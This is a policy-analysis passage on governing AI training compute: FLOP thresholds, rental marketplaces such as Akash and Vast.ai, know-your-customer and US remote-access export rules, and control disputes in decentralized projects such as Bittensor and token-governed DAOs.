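All these measures are meant to reveal computation that is hard to see, but they can't help when developers need less of it. The clearest recent example is Anthropic, which has hidden nothing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on how Anthropic's models have improved. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a further statement from that article, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and many took "considerably less". According to backslashN, the total includes reinforcement learning.

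A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world, even though Anthropic trained them in publicly known data centres. The statement also changes the comparison with pooled training. Covenant-72B used about 2,100 times less training compute than GPT-6 Astra, but at most 208 times less than these Claude models. At Epoch AI's growth rates, a 208-fold gap would close in less than four years.

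backslashN calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Such plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and the assumption fails if small clusters become dangerous too. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was speaking of most of its models and probably not of the largest, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since have made training about three times as efficient. Repeating it would then still take 10²⁶, far more than any pooled run has managed. The numbers are guesses, but the point is sound. What matters is how much computation a dangerous ability requires, and that may be more than the average frontier model takes.

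Efficiency gains don't reach everyone at once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leading companies spend much of their computing power on experiments to find better training methods, so they tend to benefit first. Some people suspect that Grok 4, despite its size, was no better than smaller rivals because it lacked those methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A pooled run of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP might gain little from a technique that saves Anthropic a lot of compute.

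Open weights save computation more simply, because a group that starts from a published model can skip pretraining. Transformer notes that a shift towards reinforcement learning could also remove the need for the large facilities and fibre networks that make training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that nobody understands this kind of training well enough to be sure.

Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, which would cover Covenant-72B and probably every Claude model, but also many harmless models. Epoch AI warns that at this level the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count only notable models.

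Officials could also measure something other than computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on a model's loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the testing organization METR who thinks this would be much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A more efficient method lowers the loss without using more FLOP, so a limit on loss would capture the improvement. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains from that stage. Officials can count chips without the owner's help, but they can learn a model's loss only if the developer reports it or lets them run the test.

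## Compute marketplaces in operation

On compute marketplaces, people rent chips from owners they have never dealt with. These marketplaces are easier to study than a future training run because anyone can read the documentation and rent a machine. But outsiders can't see what other customers are running, so the evidence about how the marketplaces are used is mostly indirect.

### One rental from start to finish

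Akash is a computing marketplace built on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, hardware owners join by publishing their capacity, prices and location on the blockchain, then run a program that monitors it for orders. Akash describes these owners as data centres, although its sample listing includes an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

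The renter writes a short file listing the software to run, the chips and memory it needs, the highest acceptable price and any preferred location. The software comes in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* puts the minimum deposit at about 5 ACT, which are credits worth roughly a dollar each. Renters can buy ACT with a credit card or get it by destroying AKT, Akash's own token.

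The order stays open for about five minutes. Owners' programs bid automatically, usually within two minutes, and the renter chooses a bid by price, location or reputation. The blockchain records a lease. The renter then sends detailed instructions directly to the owner's machine, which downloads the containers and starts them within about a minute. From then on, the owner receives payment from the deposit roughly every six seconds.

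One of the sample bids is 8,500 millionths of an ACT per payment. At that price an hour costs 5.10 ACT, so the minimum deposit would last 59 minutes. In Akash's own example it lasts more than eight hours, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The rental ends when the renter closes it, when the deposit runs out or, rarely, when the owner closes it. The renter gets back whatever is left of the deposit.

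Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes independent auditors who verify an owner's machines and sign statements about them on the blockchain. Renters can choose to consider only audited owners, but owners without an audit can still bid. According to an older Akash Network page, anyone on the network can vouch for an owner, so a statement's reliability depends on who signed it. These checks cover only the hardware, and nobody tests whether the program produced the right answer. Payment stops when the container shuts down. Covenant AI needed a validator because it paid strangers for results they might have faked, whereas an Akash renter pays for time on a machine and can see whether the program works.

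No stage of this rental includes an identity check. The ledger shows what hardware each account requested, which owner supplied it and for how long. Ordinary cloud companies don't publish this information about their customers. But an account belongs to a cryptocurrency wallet, and one person can have several wallets. A monitor could therefore add up the chips an account had rented without learning who was behind it.

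### How other marketplaces differ

The company Vast.ai runs its own marketplace. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested it for the research firm SemiAnalysis and, in *Vast.ai*, gave it a bronze rating, the lowest they still recommend. Vast.ai gives customers an identifying number and a country for each data centre but doesn't reveal who owns it. The testers looked up the internet address of the first machine they rented, which was in the Czech Republic, and narrowed the owner down to two likely companies. Customers can pay by credit card or through the cryptocurrency services Coinbase and Crypto.com.

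TensorDock is also an intermediary between renters and the hosts who own the machines. Under its *Terms of Service*, the renter makes an offer to TensorDock, which accepts it and provides the computing. Separate terms cover the hosts. SF Compute deals in whole clusters, and no home owner could meet its *Cluster Technical Requirements*, which include backup diesel, physical security, staff on call around the clock and rules for installing InfiniBand switches.

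Some smaller marketplaces identify their users. MicroDC requires both hosts and renters to upload government identification and pass a liveness check, which confirms that a real person is present. Solidus AI Tech's *Compute Marketplace Terms and Conditions* require customers to verify their own or their business's identity. A company that runs a marketplace can therefore check its customers, though neither example shows how well the checks detect false documents.

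| Service | Who runs the marketplace | What identifies a renter | What identifies an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | A blockchain network | A wallet, or a payment card | A wallet and self-declared details, sometimes audited |
| Vast.ai | A company | A payment card or cryptocurrency account | To renters, a number and a country |
| MicroDC | A company | Government identification | Government identification |

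The terms mostly deal with familiar kinds of abuse. dstack, another marketplace, prohibits illegal use, cryptocurrency mining and child sexual abuse material. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to both hosts and clients. MicroDC refuses accounts from countries under US sanctions or EU or UN embargoes. Platforms can write such rules more easily than they can detect violations, because the programs run inside containers on machines the platforms don't own.

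Marketplaces also differ in who can remove a customer. dstack can revoke the right of use it grants, and MicroDC can close an account. On Akash, the renter and the hardware owner can end a lease early, and if one owner refuses a job, the renter can put it out to bid again. But a company runs some of the services around the network. One of these services lets people contribute hardware from home, and its terms allow Akash Network to suspend an account when people dispute who owns it.

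Listings are a poor guide to how much hardware people rent. Hardware owners on Akash list their own capacity, and adding up the listings would count machines that are idle or busy elsewhere. The total would also mix gaming cards with data-centre chips several times as powerful.

### Ordinary jobs on rented machines

These marketplaces mostly offer a machine, or a group of machines, in one place. An Akash lease is with a single owner, and a renter who needs more chips has to close the lease and start again. A renter can place different parts of a job with different owners, but Akash's example is a website whose public pages run on one owner's machines while the software behind them runs on another's. Vast.ai gives the customer a container on one host and encourages the use of notebooks, in which a programmer writes and runs code a piece at a time. It offers clusters only on request. Nanos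 and colleagues conclude that Vast.ai remains a platform mainly for individual developers and hobbyists.

A customer of SF Compute can rent a cluster whose machines sit together and are connected by fast cables, so ordinary training methods work. Renting from a stranger therefore doesn't require low-bandwidth training. A customer would need it only to combine machines from several owners, which it would have to arrange separately. Pluralis, for example, has used marketplace machines in its pooled runs. Covenant AI planned to connect marketplaces and pooled training more closely. Its *Checkpoint-One* announced a rental platform called Basilica, on the same Bittensor blockchain as Covenant-72B, that was "being designed with our training runs in mind".

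The containers can hold an open model, a secret one or no model at all. But a company with a secret model has good reason not to run it on a stranger's machine, because whoever controls the machine may be able to copy the weights. Marketplaces therefore probably suit open models better, since their weights are already public.

### A cooperative alternative

People can share hardware without a market. In July 2026, Field Station, a small group in the north-east of England, planned to try co/core, a cooperative whose members run AI jobs on one another's computers. Co/core keeps a public record of completed work. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) explains why the group chose a simpler system, SwarmLLM, for its first session, in September. SwarmLLM runs one model across the computers of everyone in a shared online room, with more capable devices holding larger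 slices of it. People join with a short code instead of an account.

SwarmLLM divides a model among machines much as Pluralis does, but to run it rather than train it. It has no renter, price or outside owner, so an official who wanted to question the users of such a system would have no customer list to request. The system is also limited by the hardware people own. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of almost 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Belshaw and Watson acknowledge that a group of laptops cannot match a large data centre.

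### Customer identity checks

The best-known proposal for identifying people who rent AI hardware comes from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from the requirement that banks establish who their clients are. Compute providers would identify customers whose use exceeds a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed, so that the scheme kept covering frontier developers without burdening everyone else.

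Egan and Heim also saw this as an improvement on controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't easily take a chip back. Heim and colleagues later argued that checks on direct buyers of large amounts of compute would impose "almost no privacy burdens on consumers". In a marketplace, however, the direct buyer may be a platform that buys capacity from hosts and resells it. Checking the platform would not provide any information about the person using the machines.

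The United States came close to adopting such checks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing power and storage) to verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden extended the order to foreign resellers of American services and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) published a proposal that would have required each provider to have a customer identification programme covering new and existing accounts.

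The department has apparently never adopted the rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as reviewing them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, also describes the rule as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the parts on resellers and AI training. No federal rule of this general kind therefore seems to be in force in December 2026, and marketplaces decide for themselves whether to ask customers for their names.

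### Renting chips across borders

A Chinese company barred by American export controls from buying advanced chips could still rent them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an official opinion of January 2009, which the government confirmed in 2014. The opinion held that export rules didn't apply to providing computing capacity over a network, because no item left the country.

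Congress has been trying to change this through the Remote Access Security Act. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign persons' remote use of controlled items over a network. The department would decide the details, including which chips and countries to cover. A version from September 2024 stalled in the Senate. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that Mike Lawler brought a new version to the House floor on 12 January 2026. The House passed it that month, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July.

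Freshfields thought that Congress might add the Remote Access Security Act to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers treat as must-pass. The defence bill was still unfinished in October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House-passed version with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The Act therefore still appears to be a bill in December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't finish it before the new members arrive in January. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

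The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts remote access through controls on the chips themselves. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If an overseas data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

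Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. The 160 B200s usually quoted for Covenant-72B would come to less than half the threshold, and the 512 H200s used for INTELLECT-3 to about two-thirds.

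At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and a fifth of the lowest common compute threshold, 10²⁵. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute to train a respectable model, though not one close to the frontier. A company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would then need low-bandwidth methods to train one model across them.

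The rule may affect business beyond what it legally requires. A week after it took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI hardware, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. This is stricter than the rule, which allows amounts below the threshold. A neocloud that needs new chips every year has to take such a demand seriously, unlike someone renting out a gaming card bought two years ago.

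### Who counts as the provider

An ordinary cloud company owns the machines, signs the contract and collects the payment. A marketplace divides these roles, and the American rules assign duties to different roles. The 2024 proposal placed the duty to verify customers on the provider. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed definition of a provider failed to reflect "market realities" about who has access to customer information.

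The provider is fairly easy to identify at Vast.ai and TensorDock. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* names Vast.ai Inc. as the "Service Provider". That contract concerns personal data and wouldn't settle who the provider is under another law, but it does show that the customer deals with the company. The platform holds the account and payment details, while the host may know only that somebody is using the machine. A duty to identify customers could sensibly fall on the platform, and MicroDC has already taken on that duty voluntarily. Foreign hosts wouldn't matter much if the platform was American.

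On Akash, the hardware owner signs the lease and runs the program, so the owner looks most like a provider. But the owner sees a wallet address rather than a name, and may be a small business abroad with no means of checking passports. The protocol is software, so it can't have legal duties. Its developers could limit leases to verified wallets, but the people running the network would have to adopt the change. The company that takes credit-card payments could identify only the renters who choose to pay by card. A rule that relied on that company could cover much of Akash's ordinary business and still miss the renters with the strongest reason to hide.

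The November 2026 rule places duties mainly on those who sell, own or operate the chips. These duties depend on what they know, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them. A host with anonymous renters could hardly do that. This is not a concern for most hosts, which have fewer than 760 H100s, but it is for owners of large clusters, like the ones SF Compute lists.

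Counting separate hosts as one is harder to justify. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule treats "linked data centers" as one when a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A company training one model at several sites would fit that description well, but two unrelated hosts who merely advertise on Vast.ai would not. The machines in a pooled training run come closer because they keep their copies of one model synchronized, but no single owner operates them all, and there is no obvious party to hold responsible under the rule.

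The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because it controls exports and an American who rents out a machine at home isn't exporting anything. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that rental if the Commerce Department chose to regulate it.

### How much hardware is involved

The marketplaces probably hold a very small share of the world's AI hardware. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, a marketplace would need 157,000 H100s to hold 1 percent of the total, and one with 10,000 would hold about 0.06 percent. These marketplace sizes are hypothetical, but a service aimed at hobbyists is unlikely to have close to 157,000.

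A customer renting 760 H100s would need about 140 years to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra, so that capacity is too small to matter for frontier training. A government that checked the identities of marketplace customers would therefore learn almost nothing about who is building the most powerful models. Officials would do better to start with customers of the large cloud providers.

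Checks that begin at large purchases could miss people who rent hardware only to run a model. The two H200s that can hold GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, come to about 1/380 of the November threshold, so whoever rented them would not be checked. To catch such renters, a marketplace would have to identify every customer, which would intrude on the privacy of people doing nothing wrong.

Even without such checks, someone who rents a machine to run a model leaves more records than someone who runs the same model on a computer at home. Vast.ai has a record of the payment, and Akash has a public lease that lists a time, a wallet and the address of the machine's owner, who may remember the job.

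## Disputes over who controls decentralized projects

Building a model with many strangers takes much more joint decision-making than renting a machine from one. The people involved sometimes learn who is in charge only when a dispute breaks out. Most of the evidence on decentralized governance therefore comes from case reports, which combine the parties' conflicting accounts with whatever a public ledger recorded.

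People can share control over three parts of a project. The first is the network's rules and money, including who can change the software and who receives newly issued tokens. The second is the training run, including its data, its design and whether to publish the result. The third is the model's behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. A project can let outsiders share control of one part while a few people control the others. Different people can also control different parts. For example, Covenant AI directed the training of Covenant-72B but didn't control the network it ran on.

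### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network divided into 128 subnets, each a separate project with its own operator and token. The network regularly issues new TAO, its main currency, and shares it out among the subnets in payments called emissions. Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar, where it trained the model Covenant-72B; Basilica, a rental platform; and Grail, which worked on reinforcement learning. Templar became the third-largest subnet by market value after news of Covenant-72B spread, according to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026).

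On 9 April 2026 Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) takes its title from his statement. Dare's main charge was that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the "triumvirate", the three people whose keys authorize upgrades to the network, and changed the network whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens conspicuously during disagreements to put pressure on the company.

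Dare sold his own tokens within hours. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) found two transfers on the public ledger, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. The ledger shows that Dare sold, but not why. He could have sold because he had concluded that the network was a sham, or to cash in on a successful model.

Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he did "not have the ability to suspend emissions" and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, as any holder could. But a large holder who sold tokens would lower a subnet's emissions over the following weeks. Gaspar explains that since November 2025, emissions had depended on how much TAO people moved into a subnet minus how much they moved out,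 averaged over roughly 87 days. Dare's claim that emissions were suspended and Steeves's account of selling tokens may therefore describe the same event.

It is unclear how much Steeves sold. He said it was less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, while a supporter who runs another subnet said it was about 5 percent of Steeves's holdings. Steeves said he sold because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for contributors. But according to Gaspar's figures for 16 April, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of theirs, so this doesn't explain why he singled out Covenant, if he did.

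Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* describes a real switch for emissions that appeared later. It stops new TAO from flowing into a subnet's trading pool, although contributors and the owner still receive the subnet's own token. The switch is off by default for every new subnet, and only the triumvirate can change it. In May 2026, Steeves, under the username unconst, proposed taking the switch away from subnet owners and leaving it to the triumvirate alone, in *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (unconst, 2026).

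None of this shows that the switch existed in April, and an abandoned plan from February suggests that it didn't. The plan, ppolewicz's *Emission suppression via root validator voting*, would have let large stakeholders vote to cut off a subnet, with the triumvirate able to overrule them. Developers would have had little need to build such a power if they already had it, so Steeves's denial was probably accurate about the software. It is less convincing about his influence, since whoever controls upgrades can add a switch, and six weeks after the dispute he was rewriting the rules for one.

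Steeves conceded part of the charge about moderation. He said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in Covenant's Discord channel because Dare was removing honest criticism. Steeves could therefore overrule the project's founder in its own channel, though he later restored Dare's ability to delete posts.

Steeves didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) reports an analysis by a website called Tao Papers that traces 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 to infrastructure Steeves controlled. The other two key holders allegedly signed within minutes. The site went online the day Dare published his letter, so its analysis was hardly impartial. The quick signatures could mean that the other two approved whatever Steeves sent them, or that all three had agreed in private beforehand.

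Bittensor's own documentation shows that the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network, has central control. According to *Governance* (2026), the foundation holds all three of the triumvirate's keys, and "there is no on-chain voting today". Developers have also removed an older senate of large stakeholders. There is no such record of Steeves personally controlling the network. His formal position does little to resolve the question, because he had already resigned as the foundation's chief executive in February. TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying "not much will change".

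Gaspar is more sympathetic to Steeves. He writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations and that an AI wrote Dare's statement, though AI authorship has no bearing on whether the statement was true. Gaspar discloses that he owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor.

### What became of the subnet

Four days after Dare left, Steeves had rebuilt Templar under a new name, Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking. The 1 Trillion Parameter Run* (2026) quotes his promise to train a model with a trillion weights, nearly 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, gives the date as mid-to-late May.

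The model that came out in August had 8.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of that. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran for 70 days. Contributors took the current best model, improved it however they liked, and submitted the result. The organizers' program measured both models' loss on the same passages of text, and the new model became "king" only if its loss was lower by a set margin that chance was very unlikely to explain. Of 2,163 attempts, 203 succeeded. At the launch in April, the king's owner received all the subnet's emissions.

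The contest leaves more of the training run to contributors than Covenant AI did, letting them choose their own data, methods and hardware. The organizers still set the model's basic design and the test, and because there is a single winner, the test largely determines what kind of model comes out. In the published results, Teutonic-I scores 75.3 percent on MMLU, eight points higher than Covenant-72B, despite being about an eighth of its size. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and the organizers haven't documented whether any contributor trained on the test questions.

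Nobody seems to have taken charge of the model's behaviour. The model's page states that no safety training is documented and doesn't identify the 12 datasets used to judge the contest. The contest rewarded only better prediction of text, so a contributor who made the model more careful about harmful requests would have earned nothing for it.

### Changes to Bittensor's rules

The first reform addressed investors' fear that founders might sell their holdings and leave. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* describes the proposal, which appeared three days after Dare's exit. Previously, whoever registered a subnet kept it indefinitely. Under the new system, token holders lock up their tokens to build a conviction score, and a challenger with a high enough score can take over the subnet. In *The V431 Upgrade*, Arbos (2026) announced the system as part of the July release.

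An upgrade to the formula then accidentally made takeovers cheaper, and the developers raised the cost again. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026) records a rule, effective 14 August, that allows a takeover only if the subnet is at least a year old. The challenger must also have conviction worth more than 18 percent of the eligible tokens, all on one account, and exceed the owner's score. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) puts the median cost of a takeover at 3,915 TAO, about $1.1 million at the price in early May. An owner's locked tokens count immediately, while a challenger's take about 43 days to reach most of their weight. An alert owner with enough tokens can therefore always stay ahead, and no challenger was leading on any of the 88 eligible subnets. When the threshold was still 10 percent, Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* had argued that most challenges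 weren't worth trying.

These rules protect investors from people like Dare, but they give those people less protection from whoever runs the network. Gaspar doubts that the rules fully protect investors, because an owner could sell locked tokens in a private deal.

The reform that would answer Dare's complaint began before he made it. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes a redesign of the network's governance that was already under way in February. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that it would arrive in the summer. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out how it would work:

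1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. A second group of at most 32 people has one to two days to object. Half the seats go to the largest stakeholders and half to the owners of the most valuable subnets.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51 percent of the second group votes against it. If 75 percent vote in favour, it takes effect at once.

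Stopping a change would take 17 votes within two days if all 32 seats were filled. The reviewers couldn't propose anything, and they would hold their seats because of their wealth. It would still be a real check, since nobody outside the triumvirate has a vote now. A June preview of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) had announced the system for 24 June, but it wasn't running as of 3 August. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 439 (proposed)*, a notice from the summer, shows an upgrade waiting for the triumvirate's signatures, as before.

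### Psyche, Pluralis and public input

Nous Research also ran a Bittensor subnet. Gaspar counts it among the projects that left, and adds that it later raised money at a valuation of $1 billion. Nous then built its own network, Psyche, and used it to train Consilience 40B. Psyche keeps the record of a run, including its settings and participants, in a program on the Solana blockchain. This spreads out the record-keeping, but Nous still chose the model and the data, so a contributor to Consilience had no more say over the run than a contributor to Covenant-72B.

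Pluralis has a more ambitious goal. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), its founder, Alexander Long, promised an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the big AI companies. He expects foundation models to create enormous wealth and doesn't want a few companies to keep it. In the essay, he explains at length why training over the internet is feasible but leaves payment and incentives to later posts, and he doesn't say who the public owners would be or how they would vote. The company's later plan to keep the weights inside the network might bring contributors an income, but it wouldn't give them any control over the model's behaviour. Long had also already decided that the model would be "uncensored", which is one of the most important decisions its owners might have wanted to make themselves.

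Public-input methods ask people how a model should behave and leave all other decisions to the company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the first well-known experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small model to follow them. About half the ideas in these principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, and the resulting model showed less social bias in a standard test while doing about as well at language and mathematics.

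Anthropic chose the method, merged similar statements and decided how to use the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 with about 1,000 people from several countries. It compared their judgements of sensitive answers with its published rules, and where the two differed it made some changes to the rules and declined others. Participants influenced the rules in both cases, but they couldn't have stopped either company from ignoring them.

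The table applies the three objects of decision to these projects.

| Project | Network's rules and money | Training run | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Opentensor Foundation, with emissions depending on token trading | Covenant AI | Covenant AI |
| Teutonic-I | Opentensor Foundation, with emissions depending on token trading | Contributors chose the methods; organizers set the design and test | No documented rules |
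| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | Nous Research | Nous Research |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Pluralis | Pluralis |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 1,000 members of the public, through a process Anthropic designed |

### Who holds the votes in token-governed organizations

A few disputes can show that a power exists, but not how common it is. Public quarrels also attract reporters, while projects that settle their differences quietly leave little to study. Better evidence on frequency comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which let token holders vote on changes and spending. A holder's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they own, much as a shareholder's depends on shares.

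*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. The votes people cast are also concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each had over 5 percent of the votes on a proposal held 76.2 percent of the voting power.

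Some of this concentration comes from registration rules that were meant to help. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register before they vote, and in those 36, holders had registered an average of only 21 percent of the eligible tokens. At that average, someone with just over 10.5 percent of the eligible tokens would hold a majority of the registered ones. Many holders keep their tokens on exchanges, which don't usually vote. In 2022, the exchange Binance registered to vote on Uniswap, a trading service, but a public outcry made it withdraw.

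Vote delegation often concentrated power further, because most DAOs let a holder delegate to only one account. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' combined share of the voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The framing of a ballot may also affect votes. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes are associated with an option's position on the ballot and with the choice of the proposal's author.

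These figures count accounts, so they can understate concentration when one person owns several accounts and overstate it when an exchange's single account holds the tokens of thousands of customers. Most of the 48 organizations also provide financial services, and an AI project might attract members who care more about its decisions. Even so, a few early investors could still hold most of an AI project's tokens.

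### Buying control

Anyone can buy votes in a system where tokens carry votes and trade freely. Pahari and colleagues describe a buyer who bought many tokens in the lending service Aave and held them only for the duration of two votes. They also cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, where 10 of the attackers bought enough tokens on the open market to take the organization's entire treasury.

The usual defence against buying votes is to make voters lock up their tokens for weeks or years, so that they would suffer from any damage they caused. None of the DAOs in the sample that required this had suffered such an attack. But many holders dislike giving up the right to sell, so specialist companies offer to lock the tokens for them. The holder receives most of the profits and a substitute token that can be sold at any time, and the company gets the votes. One such company, Convex, holds 53 percent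 of the votes in the exchange Curve, which requires four years of locking for full voting power.

Bittensor's conviction system has some of the same weaknesses. It at least makes a hostile purchase slow and visible, but it also lets people buy control of a project. A buyer could try to take over a typical subnet for about a million dollars and then change what it trains.

### Slow decisions and missing responsibility

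The Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, could only fix a critical flaw through a vote that took at least nine days, according to nick.eth's *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*. An attacker could have kept exploiting the flaw during that time. The members voted to create emergency controllers that can disable the affected parts before the flaw is fixed. Bittensor's planned system could also take up to nine days, though it would be much quicker if the triumvirate and three-quarters of the reviewers agreed.

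Nine days would be a long time to leave a dangerous AI service running. Emergency powers remove the delay by letting a few people act alone, which is what members of a decentralized project wanted to avoid. Members can limit the risk of abuse by allowing those people only to pause operations and requiring a vote for any permanent change.

It can be equally hard to find anyone willing to take responsibility. Ppolewicz abandoned the plan for votes on cutting off subnets because the stakeholders "won't vote due to liability", a fear that may or may not have been legally justified. Requiring voters to prove their identity would make them accountable but reduce participation. The lender Goldfinch has this requirement, and its holders have registered only 0.43 percent of the tokens.

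Claims of decentralization can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. An official who trusted Bittensor's reputation for decentralization might conclude that nobody could change the network, although three keys were enough to do so. Teutonic-I has the opposite problem, since its page names the four people who wrote the technical report, but a long series of contributors produced the model and nobody has described what most of them did to it.

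### What shared authority can prevent

The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that a single owner can abuse its position. A company that controls a popular model can raise prices, change the model's political slant or cut off a rival, and a government can order it to do any of these. If several independent parties have to agree, one corrupt or frightened person can't act alone. Outsiders can also catch abuse. When an attacker tried to take money from Indexed Finance, a DAO, through a proposal that few people had noticed, one member raised the alarm and others voted it down at the last minute.

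The Covenant dispute offers some support for this argument, despite what Dare said about Bittensor. Dare kept the owner's key to Templar after he left. Steeves, supposedly in control of the network, had to ask people not to buy Templar's token because Dare might still be able to take their money. Anyone could see Dare's sale on the ledger within hours. Both men could also carry on with their work, Dare elsewhere and Steeves on the old subnet, whereas a founder who quarrels with an ordinary employer usually leaves the code and the model behind.

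The two men could part because Covenant AI had published its code and model, and because no one person held every key. Voting played no part, since Bittensor had no votes. The split still cost holders of the subnets' tokens up to 40 percent of the tokens' value almost instantly. Gaspar points out that a departing team may also lose its anonymous contributors.

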